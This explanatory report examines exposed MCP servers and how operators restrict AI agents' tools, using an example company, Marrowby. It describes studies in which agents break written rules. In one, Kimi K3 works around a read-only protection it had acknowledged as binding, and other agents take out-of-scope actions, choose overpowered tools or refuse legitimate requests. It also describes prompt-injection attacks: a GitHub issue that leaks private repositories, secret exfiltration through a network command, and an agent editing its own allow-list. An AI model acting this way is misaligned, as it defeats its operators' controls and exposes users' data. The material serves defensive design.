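Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz called some of the tools as well as listing them. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full tool list, about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system. One server for business reports would let a stranger map the company's data by listing every database connected to it and then querying them. Wiz avoided calls that might change or delete anything, so it doesn't know how many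 of those calls would have worked. It also doesn't say how many servers the percentages are based on.

Other people are looking for these servers too. Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from one small web host in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, a report for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks. The host ran no MCP server, but 49 addresses sent it correctly formed MCP greetings, more than sent any other kind of scan in the logs. Scanners also requested the configuration files of AI coding assistants.

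Santander Pelaez concludes that this was a broad, distributed search. Some of the 49 addresses may have belonged to researchers, because Censys and others find servers by sending similar messages. Still, the owner of an exposed server should expect strangers to find it, whatever their motives.

### Why the counts run from 640 to 64,611

Three other studies reported very different totals. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the internet four times in July 2026 and confirmed 640 servers. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, gathered 64,611 unique servers into a collection called MCPZoo. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, analysed the source code of 10,121 servers and found 90,200 tools.

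| Study | What it counted | Total | How many were open to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2025 | Servers found through Shodan | 1,862 | All 119 checked |
| Censys, April 2026 | Services that answered an anonymous scan | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Live remote servers, with or without a login | 7,973 | 3,233 (40.55%) |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Servers confirmed in any of four scans | 640 | 106 of the 464 in one scan |
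| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | Unique servers collected as software | 64,611 | Not a count of exposed servers |
| Zha and colleagues, November 2026 | Servers collected as source code | 10,121 | Not a count of exposed servers |

The biggest difference is what counts as a server. Chen and colleagues collected software from public sources and themselves ran more than 37,000 of the servers. A program in their collection may have no users, or it may run on thousands of laptops where strangers can't connect to it. Zha and colleagues worked from copies of public code and contacted no live servers. Neither total measures how many organisations have left a server open.

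Even within one project, the number of MCP servers can vary several-fold depending on the definition. For the first version of *MCPZoo*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 129,059 servers. Only 56,053 were distinct, and they got 16,356 running. All three numbers are correct, and someone could quote any of them as the number of MCP servers.

Internet scans have a similar problem with copies. Censys counts services, and it found 177 at one address. It also found 319 deployments with identical tools but a different local area code in each name. Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of address and port once, which removes repeated search results but not copies of the same server running in different places.

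The counts also differ because they were taken on different dates, though growth in MCP explains only part of the difference. Censys had been scanning for four days when it counted 12,520 services. Eight days later its total had passed 21,000, an increase of about two thirds. Thousands of new servers may have appeared in that time, but a scanner that has just started will also keep finding servers that already existed.

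Padilla's four scans, three days apart, confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the fourth. Padilla takes this as evidence that developers put servers up and take them down quickly, without a security review. Many of the missing servers probably were short-lived demonstrations. But the count had more than tripled between the second and third scans, which is hard to explain by new servers alone, so some of the change probably comes from differences in which servers each scan managed to reach.

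Studies also differ in what they mean by "without authentication". Padilla reports that 91.8% of the servers tested in depth lacked OAuth, a figure that includes servers protected by a key or a token. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but only 40.55% were open. Counting every server without OAuth as open can therefore make the problem look nearly twice as large as it is.

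The scanner's own message can affect the results. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found used the original 2024 version of MCP, while Censys found that version on only 8.3% of services and the March 2025 version on 89.4%. Under the old handshake, a server replied with the version the client proposed if it supported that version, so the results may differ only because the two companies proposed different versions.

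The Censys count is the most direct measure of how many MCP servers return a description of themselves to anyone who connects. Censys found more than 11,000 such services in late April 2026, many of them copies. The study by Zhou and colleagues is a better guide to the share of servers that do this, because it also counted servers that require a login.

### Lists that are public on purpose

An open tool list can be a deliberate choice. Wiz notes that many servers allow anonymous access by design, and that a well-built server can show its list to everyone while refusing unauthorised calls. Censys found 388 services that collect or search news and 69 servers named "weather". Servers like these probably reveal as little as the public weather tool discussed earlier, and their operators may want strangers' agents to find them.

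Marrowby might reasonably run an open server. Patients' AI assistants could use a tool called `find_free_appointment` to look for a dentist with space on Thursday, and Marrowby would want as many assistants as possible to discover it. A scan would count that server and an exposed billing server equally. A researcher would have to read the tool definitions and, in many cases, call the tools to tell the two servers apart.

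Some servers that look alarming are probably fake. Censys found one named `prod-corp-mcp-server` on 18 hosts, offering what looked like production settings and access keys. Its researchers concluded that it was most likely either a honeypot (a decoy that lures attackers so that its owner can study them) or a made-up test. Automated warnings also call for caution. Existing security scanners labelled 96.89% of the servers in MCPZoo as risky, but when Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct.

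But a login doesn't make a server safe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. So a determined outsider could get into some of the servers that count as closed.

### Harm that nobody has counted

None of these studies measured how often an agent's own `tools/list` request led to harm. The scans measure what an outsider could learn. They can't show what the other two parties who could use the map, a manipulated agent and an overzealous one, do with the definitions their host has already loaded. The SANS logs don't show what the callers would have done with a list of tools, because no MCP server was there to answer them.

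A demonstration from May 2025 comes closer. As Censys recounts, the security company Invariant Labs planted instructions in a GitHub issue, a public post that developers use to track bugs. An agent connected to GitHub through MCP read the issue and followed the instructions, which asked for a list of the user's other projects. Using access the user had given it, the agent listed the projects for an outsider and exposed information about private repositories. This shows that the attack was possible with the agents of the time, but not how often anyone has used it outside a demonstration.

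The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because real cases would be hard to spot. Intent can't be inferred from a list request, and Wiz notes that a malicious tool call looks nearly identical to a legitimate one, because the server makes its usual request with its usual credential. There are no failed logins to raise an alarm. Even a break-in can go unnoticed. When Anthropic tried to contact the organisations its models had attacked, the two it reached had not detected anything.

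To link a harm to a tool list, an investigator would need to see what the model read before it chose its next step. Anthropic could reconstruct its incidents because it had the full transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Many companies would have less evidence, since Wiz found that many deployments don't record the prompts their agents receive. If Marrowby kept only its billing server's log, it could see that the agent had issued a refund at 14:05, but not that a customer's message had told the agent to look for a tool that could move money.

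## Is it enough to tell an agent which tools it may use?

The easiest way to keep Marrowby's support agent away from the company's code is to add a rule to its system prompt, where developers put standing instructions that the model reads before anything from the user. Marrowby could list the 11 helpdesk and billing tools there and forbid everything else. But the host would still load all 20 tool definitions, and the servers would still run a call to any of them, so the rule would work only if the model followed it. Similarly, Anthropic's test models could still reach the internet after being told in their prompts that it was closed.

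Recent models usually follow rules about which tools they may use. How often they fail depends on the model, on whether someone is trying to mislead it, and on whether it has an acceptable way to stop.

### Three ways to present 507 tools

An experiment published in May 2026 compared a written rule with removing the tools altogether. It used 507 tool definitions in MCP's format and gave each agent a role, such as customer records or analytics, with permission to use only the tools for that role. Each of 200 tasks then pushed the agent towards a tool from another area. The tasks fell into four categories:

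- **Direct requests** asked openly for the forbidden action. A customer-records agent had to update a client's record and charge the client's card.
- **Indirect requests** described a problem. An analytics agent read that an audit had found users who shouldn't have access, and that it should revoke that access.
- **Escalation requests** claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval for cancelling access tokens in bulk. This category produced the highest rate of unauthorised choices, 96%.
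- **Multi-step requests** put the forbidden action inside a longer job. A software-development agent had to merge a fix for a payments system and check it by charging a test account.

Three models attempted the tasks under three conditions:

| What the model received | How often it chose an unauthorised tool |
|---|---|
| All the tools, with no rule | 48.5% to 68.5% |
| All the tools, with a written allow-list for its role | 4.0% to 37.0% |
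| Only the tools for its role | 0% |

The written allow-list named each permitted tool, prohibited calls to any others however the task was framed, and described any breach as a security violation. Even so, every model tested broke it, in 4% of tasks at best and 37% at worst.

In the third condition, a proxy between the agent and the servers removed the other tools. The proxy is a gateway that filters tools by label. Each tool definition has an extra field for its area, so a tool that creates card payments has the label "payments". When an agent requests the list of tools, the proxy compares these labels with the agent's role and leaves out any tools that don't match. It checks again when the agent calls a tool, so it still refuses the call if the agent guesses a hidden tool's name. These checks add some delay.

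### What the percentages measure

Models chose unauthorised tools in 48% to 68% of tasks in the first condition, where nobody had told them not to. The experiment's published summary reads as if they had been told. A model that can see a payment tool and uses it to charge a card on request has broken no rule it knew about. The first row of the table therefore shows how strongly the tasks pulled models towards the wrong tools, and only the second row measures disobedience.

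The second row probably overstates it, because the models had to choose a tool in every task. A real agent could say that it can't revoke access, then pass the request to a person. Here, a model could obey only by choosing a permitted tool, even if it was no use. This was easy for the customer-records agent, which could update the record and leave the card alone. The analytics agent had no permitted tool for revoking access, so to obey, it had to choose an irrelevant one. Some models may have picked the forbidden tool because it was the only one that fitted the request.

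The 0% was guaranteed, because the models chose from a list that left out the unauthorised tools. A model that chose at random would have scored the same. That guarantee is a good reason to remove tools, since Marrowby wouldn't have to test whether every new model it adopted obeyed instructions about which ones to use. But the figure doesn't show whether the labels are right. If somebody at Marrowby labelled `run_deployment` as a helpdesk tool, the proxy would pass it to the support agent, and a test that relied on the same labels would count every deployment as authorised.

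In a second experiment, which let the models decline, one model from the Qwen family completed 60.7% of legitimate tasks without filtering and 48.6% with it, a drop of about one task in eight. A test made up only of attacks would miss this drop. At Marrowby, the agent would no longer be able to resolve some ordinary tickets.

The models in these experiments were also small or are now old. Their violation rates of 4.0% to 37.0% show that a written allow-list can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often a current model would break one.

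### Newer models, and permission to stop

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, tested a situation much closer to Marrowby's. They gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, 14 kinds of office task. In each task, the agent's goal was to complete every item in a queue, but the rules made one item impossible to complete. In the invoice task, one invoice had no contract, so the agent had to suspend it. The agent also had a tool that would force the invoice through, but its instructions reserved that tool for a manager.

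Neither model used a forbidden tool in any of the 840 runs. The models could set the problem item aside and finish below 100%, which the forced-choice experiment did not allow, and they did so every time.

That is a strong result for honest work, but the researchers analysed the runs in groups of 56 or 84, which are too small to rule out true breach rates of up to 5.2% or 3.5% respectively. At 3.5%, an agent that faced such a temptation 1,000 times a week would average 35 breaches a week. The temptation was also mild. There were only 30 runs in which the agent learned, while the item was still open, that using the forbidden tool would count towards its target, and nobody posed as the manager or planted instructions in an invoice.

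Another test found that a newer model did break a clear rule. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and cut each one off partway through. A second model then continued the session, playing both the user and the computer, and led the agent to a read-only file that the agent needed to edit. When there was no rule about such files, the three models tested tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

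An agent could reasonably mistake a read-only file for a fault to repair. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a rule in the project's instructions against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped making such changes entirely. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint, then reasoned that it would have to work around it.

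This rule was about files, not tools, and the computer's responses were simulated. The result still matters for Marrowby because Kimi K3 broke the rule while trying to finish a legitimate job, without an attacker's involvement. If Marrowby moved its support agent to a different model to save money, the new model might break a rule that the old one had followed for months, even if the wording stayed the same.

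The software around the model can matter even more. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same harmless tasks with and without a written statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. In Claude Code, across three models and 76 scenarios, the statement cut the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 16–21% to 0–4%. The benefit was much smaller in a more varied set of 500 scenarios, shrinking from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 for one model.

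In that larger set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, another coding agent, which the researchers say asks before it continues. Developers may therefore prevent more out-of-scope actions by changing when the host stops for approval than by rewording the prompt.

Together, these tests make a rate of 37% look far too high for a good model that does honest work and is free to stop. None of the three tests included an attacker, though, so they can't show how well a written allow-list would hold up against a ticket designed to defeat it.

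### Harm without using a forbidden tool

A model can obey its allow-list perfectly and still reveal the tools it is forbidden to use. A written rule leaves the definitions of those tools in the model's context, so a planted instruction could get the agent to describe them in a reply to a ticket. Marrowby could add a rule against discussing tools, but it would then depend on the model to follow that rule too. Removing the code-hosting definitions before the model reads them keeps the agent from calling or describing those tools, at least if it has no other way to learn about them.

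Removing some tools does not prevent misuse of the ones that remain. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents tests in which every violation involved a permitted tool. For example, a policy might cap the size of transfers, or let an agent open only the records that belong to the person asking. One model wrote requests intended to produce violations, and Claude Sonnet 5 acted on them.

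When Claude didn't know the policy, it broke the policy in 98% to 99% of these cases. That figure has the same weakness as the first row of the table above, and the researchers had built the cases from calls that broke the policy. When Claude did know the policy, it still broke the policy in 13% to 15% of cases. It also refused about 9% of legitimate requests, so the written policy made the agent less useful without making it fully reliable.

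Filtering the tool list would have prevented none of these violations. If a persuasive ticket leads Marrowby's agent to request a refund of 900, the filter would allow the call because `issue_refund` is on the agent's allow-list, and only the amount is wrong. The billing server can compare 900 with the limit of 200 and send the request to finance, even if the ticket has misled the model.

For policies that are hard to turn into code, Shang and colleagues trained a second model as a guard, which reads the policy and judges each proposed call before it runs. The guard let violations through in about 8% of cases and blocked 6% to 7% of legitimate ones. Both rates were lower than with instructions alone, but a company that can write an exact check has no reason to accept an 8% failure rate.

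### What written instructions are still good for

Enforcement limits what an agent can do, but the agent still chooses among the tools it has left. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice in 544 scenarios. Each offered six tools that could all do the job, three of them more powerful than necessary. For instance, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system, or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database.

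Six of the eleven models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the narrower ones. Temporary failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 35 it switched to one after two narrower tools had failed. Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less as failures accumulated.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios with each tool labelled with its kind of access (read, write or administer) and a power score from 1 to 10. With neither the instruction nor the labels, Qwen3.5-397B chose a powerful tool too early in 38.4% of scenarios. The instruction alone reduced this to 9.9%, and the instruction with the labels reduced it to 2.9%.

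Those figures leave out cases where the model tried every narrower tool once without success before using a powerful one. With those cases included, the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, down from 77.2%, even though any of the narrower tools would have worked on a second try. Parkinson and colleagues call the labels "a cheap complement to enforcement rather than a substitute", which seems right. Marrowby could add them in an afternoon, provided they came from its own staff and not from an untrusted server.

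Instructions can also reduce how much private data an agent reads. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models ordinary requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. On average, the models called 1.72 times as many tools as the request required. If a customer asked for a general update on their finances, the agent might fetch their cards and home address as well as their balance.

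When the prompt listed exactly the tools a request needed, the models called almost no unnecessary tools and still called about 95% of the necessary ones. But the researchers knew which tools each request needed before they wrote the list. When they added tools the request didn't need, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added. A list of everything Marrowby's agent might need in a month would therefore do little to limit what it reads to answer one question.

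Marrowby could get some of the benefit without knowing the answer in advance. Zhang and colleagues told models to plan their calls, match each one to words in the user's request, and delete any that had no match. This cut unnecessary access to personal data by 43%, although the models also missed a few more of the tools they needed. The deletion step was essential, because models that only had to justify their calls made more of them.

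For Marrowby, the choice between an instruction and enforcement depends mostly on whether software can check the rule:

| Rule for the support agent | Where to put it |
|---|---|
| Never deploy software. | Remove `run_deployment` from the agent's list, and have the server refuse the call. |
| Send refunds above 200 to finance. | Check the amount in the billing server. |
| Open the invoice the customer mentions before listing the others. | Write it in the system prompt. |
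| Give goodwill refunds only when Marrowby was at fault. | Write it in the system prompt, and cap the total in the billing server. |

The last rule needs both. The billing server can't determine who was at fault in a dispute about a missed appointment, so the agent has to judge that from the ticket. If a customer fools the agent, the cap limits how much Marrowby loses.

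## How do allow-lists of servers and tools work?

An allow-list names the servers or tools an agent may use, and software refuses everything else. The operator writes it before the agent runs, so it works even if the model ignores its instructions. Marrowby could use one to control which servers the host connects to, which of a server's tools the model sees, or which tools a server switches on when it starts. These lists are the same for every caller and every task, unlike the variable lists in later sections.

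### Which servers the host may connect to

By default, anyone who uses Claude Code can connect it to any MCP server. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes several ways administrators can restrict this. The strictest is a file named `managed-mcp.json`, which gives everyone the same servers and stops them from adding others. A looser option is `allowedMcpServers`, a list of approved servers from which users can add the ones they want.

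The looser list is binding only if the administrator also turns on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. Without that setting, Claude Code merges the administrator's list with any list in the user's own settings, so users can approve more servers. An empty list blocks every server that users add, but if there is no list at all, every server is allowed.

Claude Code checks these rules before it loads a server, so it never requests tools from a blocked server. The rules don't change the server, which will still answer other clients. They also don't cover the connections that Claude's desktop app passes directly to its own sessions. Administrators must control those in the organisation's claude.ai settings.

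GitHub now uses the same approach for its coding assistant, Copilot. In August, it added one setting for allowed servers and another for denied servers (*MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, 2026). If Copilot can't read or verify the policy, it blocks servers.

### Which tools the model sees

Developers using OpenAI's Responses API can connect a model to an MCP server and list the permitted tools in a setting called `allowed_tools`. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* explains that this setting limits which tool definitions the model receives. The server still returns all of them, and it would still execute `issue_refund` for any other program that had the agent's credential.

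OpenAI presents the setting mainly as a way to reduce cost and delay, but also mentions it in its safety advice. By default, the developer must also approve each call, though they can waive this requirement for chosen tools.

### Which tools a server switches on

GitHub's MCP server sorts its tools into about 20 groups called toolsets, such as `issues` and `secret_protection`. The operator chooses which groups to switch on and can also name single tools. According to GitHub (2026), the two settings add together, so naming a tool extends the list instead of narrowing it. For example, an operator who switches on `repos` and `issues` and names `get_gist` gets everything in both groups plus that tool.

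Operators should also name the groups they want instead of relying on the defaults, because GitHub's June README lists five default groups and its documentation site lists three.

A separate read-only mode removes every tool that can change something, even if the operator asked for it by name. In Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), a developer ran the server in this mode and found `create_repository` missing from the tool list. When the developer called it anyway, the server returned "unknown tool".

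The developer also read the source code and found that the mode relies on a flag that GitHub's programmers set on each tool. If they set the wrong flag on a tool that writes, the server would still offer it. The article therefore also recommends an access token with narrow permissions.

GitHub also hosts a remote version of the server, where the client chooses toolsets in the URL or headers of its requests. Someone who stole the token could request different toolsets, limited only by the token's permissions.

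The table shows what happens to a tool that each kind of list leaves out.

| Fixed list | Listed? | Visible? | Callable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's server list | No, because the host never contacts the server | No | Not through this host |
| OpenAI's `allowed_tools` | Yes | No | The server would still execute a call |
| GitHub's toolsets and read-only mode | No | No | No |

### Cutting Marrowby's 20 tools to 5

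For most support work, Marrowby's agent has to find a ticket, read it, check an invoice, and then either reply or pass the ticket to a person. Five tools are enough for that. If the agent ran on OpenAI's API, this part of its configuration would set the list (leaving out the credentials):

```json
"tools": [
  {
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "helpdesk",
    "server_url": "https://helpdesk.marrowby.example/mcp",
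    "allowed_tools": [
      "search_tickets",
      "read_ticket",
      "reply_to_ticket",
      "escalate_ticket"
    ]
  },
  {
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "billing",
    "server_url": "https://billing.marrowby.example/mcp",
    "allowed_tools": ["read_invoice"]
  }
]
```

The code-hosting server doesn't appear, so OpenAI's software never contacts it. The other 15 definitions no longer reach the model:

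| Removed tools | What the agent can no longer learn from their definitions |
|---|---|
| `close_ticket`, `read_customer` | Which details a customer record contains |
| `list_invoices`, `issue_refund`, `change_plan`, `read_payment_status` | That software can pay money out, and that refunds above 200 go to finance |
| All nine code-hosting tools | That the agent's connection can change source code, and where the company deploys its software |

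If an attacker now planted an instruction to list the tools that can move money, the agent would have none to report. The five remaining definitions still disclose a little. `read_invoice` mentions the EU and UK ledgers and includes a realistic invoice number. Marrowby could remove the mention of the ledgers, because the server can determine which one to use, and replace the invoice number with a pattern. The queue names in `escalate_ticket` have to stay, since the model needs them to choose a queue.

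The agent might also find the refund limit in an old ticket where a colleague explained it to a customer. To block calls to `issue_refund` as well as hide it, Marrowby could run a separate copy of its billing server for the support agent, with only `read_invoice` enabled.

### Why a deny-list is weaker

A deny-list names what an agent may not use and allows everything else. Marrowby could limit its support agent to the same five tools today by denying the other 15. But if the finance team later adds `write_off_debt` to the billing server, the deny-list will have no entry for it, so the support agent will get the tool the next time its host fetches the server's tool list. With an allow-list, the agent doesn't get the new tool unless somebody adds it to the allow-list.

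Renaming a tool has a similar effect. If the billing team renamed `issue_refund` to `refund_invoice`, a deny-list would stop blocking it, probably without anyone noticing. If they renamed `read_invoice`, an allow-list would block it, and somebody would notice as soon as the agent couldn't check an invoice.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, lets the builder choose between these behaviours. According to Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*, connecting a server turns on all its tools. If the builder turns off the "Allow all" switch, tools that the server adds later are off by default. Leaving the switch on saves time on maintenance, as Microsoft says, but the builder then accepts whatever tools the server's owner adds later without the chance to review them first.

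An administrator who writes a deny-list also has to anticipate every form that a forbidden item can take. In Claude Code, a rule against `https://staging.example.com/*` doesn't block a server at the same address on port 8443, because a rule without a port number covers only the standard port. The same oversight in an allow-list would block a server that the administrator meant to permit.

Deny-lists are still useful for exceptions. An administrator could allow every server on the company's domain and deny the one used for testing. Claude Code blocks a server on the deny-list even if it also matches the allow-list.

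### Names that another server can copy

Claude Code users choose a label for each server they add, so an allow-list that permits the label `github` would let through any server a user gives that name. Anthropic warns that an entry that matches this label "is not a security control" and advises administrators to match a remote server by its web address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. GitHub gives the same warning about Copilot.

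Mixing the two methods can easily leave a gap. If a Claude Code allow-list contains at least one web address, remote servers can't be allowed by name. But if the list contains a name and a command but no web address, any remote server with that name is allowed, whatever its address.

Copilot has a second kind of allow-list, based on a catalogue of approved servers that the company hosts. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says that this method matches only names or identifiers, so developers can bypass it by editing a configuration file. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends the managed settings file instead, which users can't override.

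Even an exact command doesn't fully identify a local server. Claude Code compares the command and its arguments but not the environment settings, some of which can change what code the program loads. An administrator can control these settings too by defining the whole server in `managed-mcp.json`.

The Model Context Protocol specification also warns that tools on different servers can share a name. If Marrowby's host merged all its tools and compared them with a list of five bare names, any connected server could offer its own `read_invoice`, and it would pass the check. The configuration above avoids this by attaching each list of tools to one server's address.

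### A permitted tool that changes later

An allow-list identifies approved tools by name, but a server's owner can change what a tool does without renaming it. Suppose Marrowby's billing team adds an optional argument to `read_invoice` that emails a copy to any address. The name still matches, so the support agent can now send invoices to strangers. OpenAI warns developers that servers may change how their tools behave, and the owner of a malicious server could wait until a tool is approved before changing it.

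Marrowby can guard against this by storing the tool's approved definition and comparing it with each new list. If anything differs, including the arguments, the host withholds the tool until a person has reviewed it. The billing team could also catch accidental changes before release. GitHub's server project includes tests for this, which check whether the format of a tool's arguments has changed unexpectedly.

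ChatGPT applies a similar safeguard to the apps that companies build on MCP servers. Only administrators and owners can publish a custom app, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. A reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in the OpenAI forum thread *MCP App updates / notification* explains that ChatGPT then uses a "frozen" snapshot of the app's tools until an administrator refreshes and republishes it. If the server's tools change in an incompatible way before then, users may get errors, and ChatGPT doesn't alert the administrator that an update needs review.

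A snapshot fixes what the model reads, but the server's owner can still change what a tool does. According to another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, ChatGPT sends calls to the live server even while the tool list is locked. If Marrowby's billing team changed `read_invoice` to email every invoice somewhere, but left its definition the same, comparing definitions would not detect the change.

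For software that Marrowby runs itself, the remedy is to approve one version and install only that version. Some allow-lists can't enforce this. The *MCP Registry Allowlist* for the coding agent Amp approves a local server's package by name, whatever its version. Marrowby can't hold a vendor-hosted server to one version, so it has to trust the vendor and limit what the agent's credential permits.

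### One tool that can do hundreds of things

An allow-list of tool names can only permit or refuse a whole tool. Suppose the billing server offered `run_query`, which runs any query on the billing database, and Marrowby allowed it instead of `read_invoice`. The list would still have five entries, but the agent could read every invoice in both ledgers and perhaps change them.

Allowing one tool can permit more actions than its name suggests. GitHub's `actions_run_trigger` takes a `method` argument, and starting an automated job is only one of the options. An operator who allows the tool allows every method. GitHub puts the methods that only read information in separate tools, so read-only mode can remove `actions_run_trigger` and keep those.

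The usual remedy is to split a broad tool into narrow ones. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026), a guide for people who run shared servers, gives the example of a `manage_cart` tool that creates, edits, empties and checks out a shopping cart. Four separate tools would be easier to restrict and audit. At Marrowby, `read_invoice` could accept only an invoice number, with the query written into the server's code. A second tool could report whether an invoice had been paid.

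Somebody has to write each narrow tool, and the agent will have no tool for a question nobody anticipated. If a vendor controls the broad tool, Marrowby could put its own small server in front of it and offer only the actions Marrowby needs.

A tool can also do more than it appears to. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Claude Code, which at the time required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for one that tests network connections. Attackers could plant instructions that made the agent use this command to send secrets off the developer's machine. The paper's proposed remedy is to restrict the command to trusted or approved destinations. For Marrowby, the equivalent is to check the arguments of every permitted tool that can send information outside the company.

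### A list that the agent can edit

Christodorescu and colleagues also describe an attack on Amp, an agent that could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without asking. An attacker could plant instructions that made Amp add a command to the list or connect to a server the attacker controlled. Either method let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. The researchers recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any edits.

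Claude Code's `managed-mcp.json` is in a system folder, and only a program with administrator rights can put it there. This protects it from an agent running under an ordinary account, but not from one running as an administrator. An agent that can write to the user's files may be able to change a list in the user's own settings, which is another reason to turn on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`.

Marrowby's original setup had the same weakness if the company kept the support agent's allow-list in a code repository. The agent could have proposed a change to its own list with `open_pull_request` and, after somebody accepted it, deployed it with `run_deployment`. Removing the code-hosting tools prevents the agent from doing this. Marrowby's developers may have other agents that edit the same repository, so a person should still have to approve every change to the list.

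### What the lists cost

With the shorter list, the support agent can no longer issue refunds. If 30 customers a week need one and each refund takes four minutes, Marrowby's staff will spend two hours a week on them. The agent also can't search for an invoice, so it has to ask for the number when a customer leaves it out. Marrowby might decide that `list_invoices` is worth restoring.

An allow-list can also block work by mistake. If a machine running Amp can't reach the company's catalogue of approved servers, Amp blocks every MCP server that the machine would start. GitHub's server won't start if its allow-list contains a tool name that doesn't exist, although old names keep working after GitHub renames a tool. These failures are safer than letting everything through, but someone has to fix them before work can resume.

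When an administrator blocks a server that someone already uses in Claude Code, the server disappears from that person's list without warning, so the person may not know that a policy removed it. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users when they introduce a restriction.

Administrators also have to recheck their lists after software updates. Older versions of Claude Code checked the servers in `managed-mcp.json` against the allow-list, and some administrators may have relied on this to block certain servers. Since version 2.1.259, most of those servers skip the check, so blocked servers can start without notice after an update. Administrators can test whether `managed-mcp.json` is in force by trying to add a made-up server, which Claude Code should refuse before it contacts anything.

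Removing unused tools also makes each request smaller, which offsets some of this effort. Kearns reports that, in measurements from GitHub's own automated workflows, a server with 40 tools added 10 to 15 kilobytes of definitions to every turn. Removing the unused tools saved 8 to 12 kilobytes per call and didn't change the agents' behaviour.

In one of those workflows, an agent that only had to scan changes to local files called `search_repositories` 342 times in a single run. Those calls made up 58% of all its tool calls, even though the tool was irrelevant to the job. It is therefore better to base an allow-list on what the job requires than on which tools agents use most. In GitHub's case, a list based on use would have put `search_repositories` at the top. Claude Code can record which tools people's agents use, and those records are useful for finding permitted tools that no agent ever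 calls.

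## How can a server or gateway show each caller a different list?

Marrowby's allow-list took refunds away from the support agent, but the finance team's billing agent needs them to do its job. With fixed lists, Marrowby would have to run a separate copy of the billing server for each agent. If the server identifies each caller, one copy can give the two agents different lists.

### What a list may depend on

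Under the version of MCP released in July, a server may vary its tool list according to the authorisation a request carries, but the list must not vary by connection or as a side effect of earlier requests. It can still change over time, for instance when the billing team releases a new tool.

Older servers could reveal tools in stages because the tool list could depend on the session, which tied a series of requests together. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, gives the example of a database server that added `query` and `list_tables` to the list after an agent called `connect_database`.

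Sessions lasted for different lengths of time in different hosts. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open until the user quit. Hosts also could not safely reuse a stored list, because the list could differ between sessions. A host that started ten sub-agents (helper agents that each take on part of a job) and used three servers had to request 30 lists. Under the new rule, it can request three and share them among the sub-agents, as long as they use the same credential.

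The database server now has to list all three tools from the start. `connect_database` returns an identifier, and `query` fails without it. The agent still has to connect to a database before it can run a query, but it can now see that `query` exists before connecting. Developers who used staged lists to hide a tool have to use permissions instead.

The identifier doesn't replace those permissions. It can end up in chat logs or in a sub-agent's instructions, so Alexander recommends that servers with authorisation check both the identifier and the caller's credential on every call.

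### From a token to a list

When the support agent's host asks Marrowby's billing server for its tools, the exchange goes like this:

1. The host attaches an access token to the request. Where an HTTP server uses MCP's authorisation rules, every request needs one, including a request for a list.
2. The server checks that the token is valid, hasn't expired and is meant for this server. It must reject a token meant for the helpdesk server.
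3. The server reads the caller's identity and scopes from the token.
4. The server applies Marrowby's policy, which states the permissions that each tool requires.
5. The server returns the tools whose requirements the caller meets.
6. When the agent later calls a tool, the server checks the token and the policy again before running it.

A gateway can do the same for several servers at once. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, HTTP requests have had to carry headers for the method and the tool name since July, so a gateway can distinguish a call to `read_invoice` from a call to `issue_refund` without reading the message body. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article from a company that sells authorisation software, advises gateways to check that the headers match the body. Otherwise, a caller could name a harmless tool in the header and a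 different one in the body.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to a comparison of sets. Let $T$ be the set of tools on the server, $R(t)$ the permissions that tool $t$ requires, and $P(c)$ the permissions that caller $c$ holds. The list for that caller is

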